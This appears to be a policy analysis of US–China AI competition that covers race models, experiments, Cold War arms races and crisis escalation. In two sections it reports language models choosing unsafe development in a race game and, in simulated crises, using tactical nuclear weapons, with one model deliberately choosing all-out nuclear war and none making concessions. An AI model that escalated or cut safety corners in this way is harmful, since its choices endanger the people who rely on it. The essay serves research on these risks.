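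| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill matters more, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Skill matters less, lower enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5)** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that cuts safety might already be winning and would add danger for no gain. Once each team knows its own capability, the weak ones take more risks. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals the gap between the teams divided by their enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a gap of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a gap of 1 leaves none. Extra teams make close finishes more common, so with five teams in the top row instead of two, the chance of disaster under full knowledge rises from 42% to 67%.

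In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady fraction g of full speed. Once the better of the two systems gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The companies can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

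Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and always racing is not. Between these cutoffs, pacing and always racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

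Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. With g at 0.5, a company that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the rival's delay in finding out is short enough. Pacing fails at any delay when risk is low and can survive any delay when risk is high. They suggest that companies could shorten the delay by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models.

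The two models differ most in timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies choose again at every moment, so a company that sees its rival speed up can speed up too. Companies have much less reason to cheat because they expect that response.

The effect of knowing a rival's capabilities also depends on how likely a small lead is to decide the race. In Armstrong's model, the top score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck and found that mutual knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are very likely to prove decisive. When luck matters more, openness lowers the risk overall, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. They illustrate both effects with a few selected historical cases, which do not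 test the model. The Soviet Union's public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 set off a space race, whereas South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking rivals to build their own.

Even fast news about a rival's conduct can do harm when trust is poor. *Racing to Ruin*, another paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can't resume racing once they stop. Each fears that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither company gains by stopping when it expects the other to race until disaster. Faster news encourages a company to stop first, since a sensible rival will soon follow. But it also reduces what a company loses by racing until the rival's stop is confirmed, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. In one worked example, faster news initially breaks an agreement to stop together, and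 only much faster news makes it safe for one company to stop alone.

Washington and Beijing seem to have the less useful kind of openness. Both can tell from released AI models that they are close, and in Armstrong's model that knowledge makes teams reckless. Neither can reliably see whether the other is speeding up in private, which is what companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know. Competition may make this worse, since Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy. Sarah Kreps, in the collection with Mueller, suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because rivals would spend less time guessing. Her proposal would require the race to stay open as it sped up. Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed is itself the danger.

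### When self-interest favours stopping

A state can hold back out of self-interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would benefit each of two rival states. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing disaster. Pausing carries no such risk but makes winning less likely. They measure the harm from a disaster, C, relative to the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1.

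When two states are exactly level in a winner-takes-all race where small advantages matter a great deal, the paper's formulas give two turning points, at a C of about 1.6 and about 8.9. Both states race if C is below the first. Between the two, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in the trust dilemma. Above the second, each pauses even if the other races. If the outcome is less predictable, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to bring victory.

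When one state is far ahead, the two may behave differently. The leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard may race because it expects to lose and so has little to protect. The leader's restraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the laggard will hold back.

Some models give much less reason for hope. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the catastrophe might be. Abraham and colleagues' model shows how that can happen. If one country cuts corners, both suffer the harm of a catastrophe, c, whatever the other does, so c doesn't affect the other's decision and joint racing stays stable however large c is. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because a careful state may still win, and if it does, the AI is safe. The results differ over whether one state's restraint makes the world safer while its rival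 races. It may well do so if that state is in the lead, but a distant laggard's restraint would change little.

When the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose repeatedly, the threat of renewed racing can sustain restraint, provided that both do better before AGI arrives by holding back together than by racing. The threat weakens if AGI may arrive in the next round, because there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. People who think AGI is close therefore have more reason to want promises of restraint but less reason to rely on them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, could create conditions for cooperation.

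Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly expect a disaster to do serious harm, which would make a moratorium more likely. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. Much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. The *Qiushi* article is newer and supports their argument. But expecting more harm from a disaster favours a pause only if governments' fear of losing has not also risen.

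### What the models leave out about governments

In all of these models, each state or company is a single player with clear preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit that real policy results from contests within each country, and that a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a safer decade. When Trump refused the slowdown that AI executives wanted in September, it was unclear what "America" had chosen. The models also assume that a government can easily carry out its choice, but a Chinese leader who wanted a pause would have to stop ambitious laboratories as well as the PLA.

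Real rivals also share fewer beliefs than the rivals in these models. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the value of winning and the size of the danger, and they list differing perceptions as a question for later work. An American who expects an intelligence explosion and a Chinese planner who thinks of AI as a new steam engine don't see the same stakes, and each may misread the other's caution or confidence. The countries' incentives can also differ, since one may gain more from coming first.

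Most of the models treat AI as a single prize that one side wins at one moment. That assumption fits superintelligence better than drones or targeting software, which armies improve and replace for years. An army that falls behind in drone software one year can take the lead the next, so the penalty for being left behind may be much smaller than −4, and p would not need to be so high.

Two-player models also leave out everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, and warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for all. Even between Washington and Beijing, a single p can't describe the rival, because an American estimate of Chinese restraint has to cover Xi, the economic planners, the PLA and companies such as Z.AI, any of whom could race while the others held back.

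## What do experiments and past arms races show?

The formal race models assume that players work out their best move and make it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a race game and recorded what they did. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players' average age was 28, and nearly half were South African.

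### A race for two pounds

Each player ran a company racing against one other player's company. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which took them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps and also earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

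The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Choosing Unsafe in every round brought the full risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and choosing it in half the rounds brought half of that. The loser ran no risk. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, a player could expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
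|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair who always played Safe did far better than a pair who never did. But players at every level had a reason to play Unsafe once, because a single Unsafe choice was enough to take the whole prize from a rival who kept playing Safe. Even in the 90% group, that one choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

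Fernández Domingos and Han found that people facing a 90% risk played no more safely than people facing a 60% risk, contrary to their registered prediction. Both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A group facing a 10% risk, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, only eight percentage points more, or about a third of a standard deviation.

Players' willingness to take risks did not predict their unsafe choices. It was measured before the race, when each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. One pick is a crude measure of character, but the result does not support the idea that a country could avoid a reckless race by keeping reckless people out of office.

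The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The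 researchers had not registered a prediction about race position, and they call this part of their work exploratory.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much more risk people take when they have one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster or a war would hurt both sides. The Future of Life Institute, which favors a moratorium, funded Han's work, though the paper reports plainly that its registered predictions failed.

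### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven commercial language models through the same race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. If a government used language models to rehearse a race, how cautious or reckless the simulated rival was would depend on which model it used.

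GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%. But people mostly responded to their rival's last move, while nothing the researchers measured strongly predicted what GPT-5.4-nano would do. People also played in more varied ways. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, and human players used all of them, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

A one-sentence description of a company's executive could reverse how a model responded to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the researchers described the executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

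It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven commercial models, which are more capable. The results describe how particular models respond to particular prompts, and are poor evidence of how a government or a person would behave.

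### A role-playing game with a referee

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which small teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to two political moves and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what recurred in 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, between 2020 and 2024.

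Companies usually sided with their own country's government. They stressed safety to officials but often neglected it in private. Teams stole one another's AI models and research secrets. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, but players found agreements hard to trust and often deceived one another. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI. The facilitators grew much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI and more willing to accept China "winning", provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

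Games like this are good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked. Even in an artificial setting, a team can learn that it has signed an agreement without a way to check compliance. But how often an event happens in the games doesn't show how likely it is in the real world. Losing teams may have attacked because real governments would, or because the facilitator's ruling made an attack look feasible.

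The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. One aim of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about those risks is common. None of the in-person games was in China. A group of British students playing the Chinese leadership may mainly show what British students would do in its place, a problem known as mirror-imaging.

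### What nobody has asked the public

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Respondents who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. This may be because people who think AI is dangerous are especially afraid of facing an enemy that has it, but a correlation can't confirm that.

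No published experiment seems to have tested whether news of Chinese progress makes Americans more willing to support military AI, or whether news of American progress has that effect in China. Researchers could test this simply by showing half of a random sample a report of a rival's breakthrough and the other half an unrelated story, then comparing the two groups' support for military AI. American companies and officials plainly expect the race argument to persuade people, but how well it works is unknown.

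### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began with a fear, reasonable at the time, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following summer Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Refugee physicists in the United States were alarmed, and Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. But in 1942 German officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept their programme small, just as the United States was starting an industrial effort that would cost about $2 billion.

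The United States raced to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, before the American bomb was ready, the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The American project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the threat of a German bomb had gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, although Japan had never been the reason for the race.

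The decision to start the Manhattan Project is easy to defend, since the opposite mistake could have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb. By late 1944, however, the project no longer depended on the belief that Germany was racing to build one. The US still had a war to win in the Pacific, and the government had already spent most of the money. When an American commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, it was invoking a project that continued after the US learned that it was not in a race with Germany.

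### The missile gap

The fear of a missile gap also began with real Soviet advances. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched Sputnik. That December, the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to 10 prototype missiles at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In a February 1959 review, the CIA (1959) predicted that it would have 500 missiles, probably in 1962 but possibly as early as 1961.

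Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret CIA history, compare the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established:

| Middle of | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1960** | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| **1961** | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| **1962** | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
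| **1963** | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

Even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. By August 1959, analysts had seen 25 Soviet missile tests where they had expected 30 to 40, and a panel of outside experts correctly concluded that Moscow was not in a desperate hurry. But the tests continued, so the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile in large numbers. Soviet leaders had in fact decided to build only a few of these cumbersome weapons and wait for a better one. An American analyst who sees the PLA test a drone swarm today could make the same mistake by treating the test as a sign of mass production.

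In February 1960 the CIA had yet to identify a single Soviet launch site for these missiles. This reassured few people, because a country as secretive as the Soviet Union might have hidden them. The agencies also disagreed about what Moscow wanted. Major General James Walsh, who ran Air Force intelligence, thought it was seeking decisive superiority. A crucial question in the *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, was whether a rapid build-up could let Soviet leaders "impose their will" in 1961. People who believe AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage now fear that a rival could impose its will in the same way.

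Each service's forecast also suited its own interests. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, records that in the previous year the Army and Navy had expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force was building America's own land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. Its officers may still have believed their forecast. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he understood only later that the Air Force and the CIA had prepared rival estimates.

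Better intelligence, including satellite photographs, ended the argument. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50. Even the corrected estimate was at least twice the true number.

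The CIA later denied that its forecasts had caused the scare. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) grants that they contributed but puts more weight on the Soviet feats of 1957, which had impressed analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending itself, but its argument has merit, because Americans could see Sputnik in the sky and few of them had read the secret estimates.

In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each superpower responded even to what the other might realistically do (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Yet he also insisted that security depended on preparing for a "worst plausible case" (McNamara, 1967). If both superpowers followed that advice, each would keep giving the other new preparations to react to.

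### When the fear was justified

The September 1961 estimate that lowered the count of Soviet intercontinental missiles also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Analysts had given nearly the same figure in June, and the new evidence made them more certain of it. West Europeans were therefore right to fear Soviet missiles, even though Moscow had barely begun to build the intercontinental missiles that most worried Americans.

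The hydrogen bomb better supports the view that a rival will race whatever happens. When President Harry Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop one, Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on theirs since 1948. They tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first full-scale American test. If the United States had paused, the Soviet Union probably would not have done the same. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

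American missile forecasts later became too low. By 1966 the Soviet Union was deploying well-protected intercontinental missiles faster than American analysts had predicted the year before. An analyst who had learned from the missile gap to discount every warning would have missed that build-up. It is hard to say how much the Soviet Union was following its own plans and how much it was catching up with an American force built partly because of a false estimate.

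### Do arms races lead to war?

A few famous cases can't show how often arms races end in war, so political scientists have tried to count. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 disputes and scored each pair of rivals by multiplying the rates at which the two had been arming, which was meant to give a high score only if both had armed quickly at the same time. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

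Critics found those results suspiciously strong. Wallace had split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war could count many times. His index, which multiplied the two countries' rates, could also be high when one country was arming very fast and the other hardly at all. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the coding and the index, and found a much weaker link in a replication. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and it remained without the contested pairs from the world wars.

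| | Became a war after an arms race | Became a war without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample, one of several tests** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures cover only disputes that were already serious, so they do not mean that an arms race has a 26% chance of ending in war. Even among these disputes, about three-quarters of those that followed an arms race stopped short of war. Later studies, including one that Diehl published with Toby Rider and Michael Findley in 2011, found that arms races were linked to war mainly between established rivals. The United States and China fit that description, and Taiwan is a possible cause of war between them.

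None of this settles whether arms races cause wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked researchers to find out whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if new weapons tempted one side to strike first, indirect if years of arming brought hardliners to power who then handled a dispute badly, and spurious if countries armed because they already expected to fight. Britain's rearmament in the late 1930s fits the spurious case, because Britain rearmed in response to Hitler and its rearmament did not cause the war that followed.

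The data also leave out the best evidence for deterrence. Every case begins with a dispute, so the data can't include a build-up that frightened a rival into avoiding one, which is what supporters of deterrence think a successful build-up does. Comparing only established rivals removes part of the problem, since they are all somewhat hostile, but the most frightened of them are still likely to arm fastest.

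### What carries over to two nuclear powers

Most of the wars in these statistics took place before 1945, when a government could hope to win a major war and survive it. Countries with nuclear weapons have still fought each other. Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. But all four governments kept the fighting limited, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed in an arms race for four decades without a direct war.

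Kempkey and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from that record. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of smaller wars, and none of these turned into a war between them. Kempkey and colleagues credit leaders with managing a high risk well, sometimes only just. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Officials usually had hours to decide, and they could use communication channels built in response to earlier crises.

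Arithmetic supports the warning. If the chance of war had been 2% a year, the superpowers would have had a 45% chance of avoiding war for 40 years. We therefore can't tell from one peaceful run whether the rivalry was safe or fairly dangerous.

The laboratory race is even less like a contest between nuclear powers. Its players were strangers risking a few pounds, while presidents have advisers, time to think and far more to lose. The losing player also could not hurt the winner. A country that fell behind in military AI would still have its nuclear weapons, which gives the country ahead a reason for caution that no player in the experiment had.

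The players' tendency to respond to a rival's moves is the finding most likely to apply to real arms races, because it also appears in the record of the Cold War. But after every round, the players saw exactly what their rival had done and how far ahead or behind they were. They could not make the mistake American leaders made in 1960, when they were reacting to Soviet missiles that did not exist. Correcting that mistake took about four years and required satellite photographs. A false belief about a rival's targeting software could last much longer, because software does not need launch sites that a camera can find.

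## How could the competition lead to war?

Two countries can arm against each other for decades without fighting. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition over AI would cause a war only if it gave a leader a motive for using force that they would otherwise lack, and the leader decided that force was worth the risk. Mueller assumes that wars don't start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong.

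Many people who worry about military AI fear inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis grows more violent though neither side intends it. That fear is compatible with Mueller's view, because software could start a firefight that nobody ordered, but the fighting would last a week only if people kept it going. Ships might already have sunk before people took charge, which would make stopping harder.

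### When commanders fear a faster enemy

A missile skimming the waves comes over a ship's horizon about 30 kilometres away. If it is flying at just under the speed of sound, the crew has less than two minutes to react, and if it is three times as fast, about half a minute. Navies have therefore let some close-in guns fire automatically since the 1980s. With AI, the same reasoning extends to decisions that people used to make more slowly, such as which vehicle to strike or where to send a swarm of drones.

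A commander who expects a fast enemy may give software permission to fire in advance, because waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. The software might then fire by mistake or in a situation that nobody tested. If the other side has delegated too, its software fires back, and the battle begins before either government knows about it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars". The term echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% before they largely recovered, all within an hour. Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices fall too fast, but there is no similar mechanism for pausing a battle between two navies.

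Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system misidentified each aircraft as an incoming missile, and its crew had little time to check. Those deaths led to an inquiry because the airmen were on the same side as the Patriot crews, but a similar error over the Taiwan Strait could kill Chinese pilots and provoke retaliation.

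*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND war game set in an imagined East Asian crisis. Some players switched their forces to autonomous mode to show resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. This was a single game, but autonomy could also show resolve in a real crisis, because an enemy can't talk a machine out of firing. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make even nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government could therefore deliberately hand decisions to machines in a crisis, even if it had no need for speed.

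Faster software can also give commanders more time to think, for example by sorting sensor data in ten seconds instead of ten minutes. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending towards them when their own instruments showed it climbing. Automatic guns have been at sea for over 40 years without starting a war, but they defend one ship at close range, so their record is weak evidence of how safe it would be to let software choose targets across a whole theatre.

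### A drone lost near Taiwan

Suppose an American surveillance drone disappears from its operators' screens while watching a large PLA exercise around Taiwan. From the control room, the operators cannot tell whether its engine failed, Chinese jamming cut its link, or a Chinese ship shot it down. If a ship did shoot it down, they cannot tell whether the ship's software mistook the drone for an attacker, or whether the captain or Beijing ordered the shot.

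The American commander will interpret the loss based on what they already believe. Suppose accidents and jamming bring down a drone on 4% of such flights, and an attack ordered by Beijing would always succeed. On a quiet day, the commander might put the chance of such an order at 2%, and the loss should raise that to 34%. In a crisis, the commander might start at 20%, and the same loss would raise it to 86%. If accidents and jamming brought down drones on 20% of flights instead, the crisis figure would rise only to 56%, because the loss would be weaker evidence of an attack.

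The commander might then send a crewed aircraft to search the area, with fighters to protect it. Chinese officers, who may not know that their own ship's software fired, would see armed aircraft heading for their exercise. They might jam the aircraft or send up their own fighters, and another mistake could then kill someone.

There is good evidence that losing the drone would not by itself cause much escalation. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave national security professionals the same crisis but varied whether the aircraft they lost had a crew, and those who lost an uncrewed aircraft retaliated less. Governments have behaved similarly. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2016 Chinese sailors seized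 an American underwater drone off the Philippines and gave it back five days later. By contrast, when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days.

A government that minds losing a drone less than losing a crew may send more drones into dangerous places, and its rival may feel freer to shoot them down. If each incident is half as likely to escalate but incidents are three times as common, the total risk rises by half.

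Lin-Greenberg's finding also applies only when the target is an uncrewed machine. In a war game that the Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025, Washington staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. After an AI-enabled defensive system misfired on an American ship, the players were on the brink of all-out war, according to a participant's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The designers had scripted the misfire, and the players could only guess how real Chinese leaders would react.

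Cyber intrusions can make a crisis harder to interpret. In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's training drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in 2027, the PLA effectively quarantines Taiwan while American intelligence detects preparations for a cyberattack. Such preparations are ambiguous, because a hacker who has broken into a port's computers could be there to spy or to shut down the port.

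Hidden intrusions could also distort each side's view of its own strength. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems, so that both sides expect to win. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, thinks intrusions could make war slightly less likely. A general who suspects that hackers are inside the army's networks can't be confident that a complicated operation will work, and may prefer not to start one. Who is right depends on whether leaders realise that their own systems may be compromised.

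A crisis could also begin far from Taiwan. Kempkey and colleagues describe how a smaller war could draw in great powers on opposite sides, then escalate despite efforts to calm it. They note that researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. Patrons have often restrained the countries they armed by keeping their distance and stalling, which becomes harder if autonomous weapons leave only hours or minutes to decide. Still, Kempkey and colleagues call this direct route only "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of a great-power war.

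### Could AI find the submarines?

Nuclear deterrence works only if each side believes it could strike back after an attack. The United States and China protect that ability partly by hiding missiles on submarines, and China also moves missiles on trucks. The fear is that AI could combine satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals well enough to find them all, or could break into the networks that carry launch orders. A government that believed this might keep its forces on higher alert or plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. It would then have less time to discover that a report was false.

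Fearon replies that a disarming attack would still be extraordinarily difficult. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment, using thousands of parts that all had to work, and could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each success was independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37%. At 95% per launcher, it would be under 1%.

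The defender could also respond. Fearon suggests decoys, random movements and command systems with no connection to outside networks. Ballistic missile submarines could hide in large lakes, where an enemy's navy can't follow them. If a missile shield became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle bombs in instead. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

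The calculation above is less reassuring about command networks, because one flaw could disable many launchers at once. Fearon expects good encryption and isolation to protect these networks, and points out that an attacker who only disabled a command system would have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired it. This is probably true of a well-prepared country. But some of the remedies are dangerous. For example, designing a missile to need no contact after launch protects it from hackers but also prevents its owner from recalling it.

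Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike just because AI has improved the odds. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch might appeal to a weaker state losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false, a human check that a system launching automatically on warning would lack.

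Even without a disarming strike, a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side with better AI might win every battle around Taiwan and still face an opponent that cared more about the island and would accept more risk. Better AI would therefore give neither country a safe way to conquer the other, which should weaken the case for racing to get it.

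### Language models as nuclear leaders

Several recent studies put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early test in which models chose from 27 possible moves each day over a simulated fortnight. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear war.

Payne used newer models and a more elaborate game. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do, from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

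| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more violent one, though the moves GPT-5.2 had chosen were already extreme. Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

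GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to the deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. A leader who believes that a rival is months from a permanent lead in AI would also face a deadline.

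League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the design of such games causes much of the violence. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and let them write any move they liked instead of picking from a menu. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't answer the question conclusively, but the result is a reason not to treat Payne's percentages as a fixed trait of the models.

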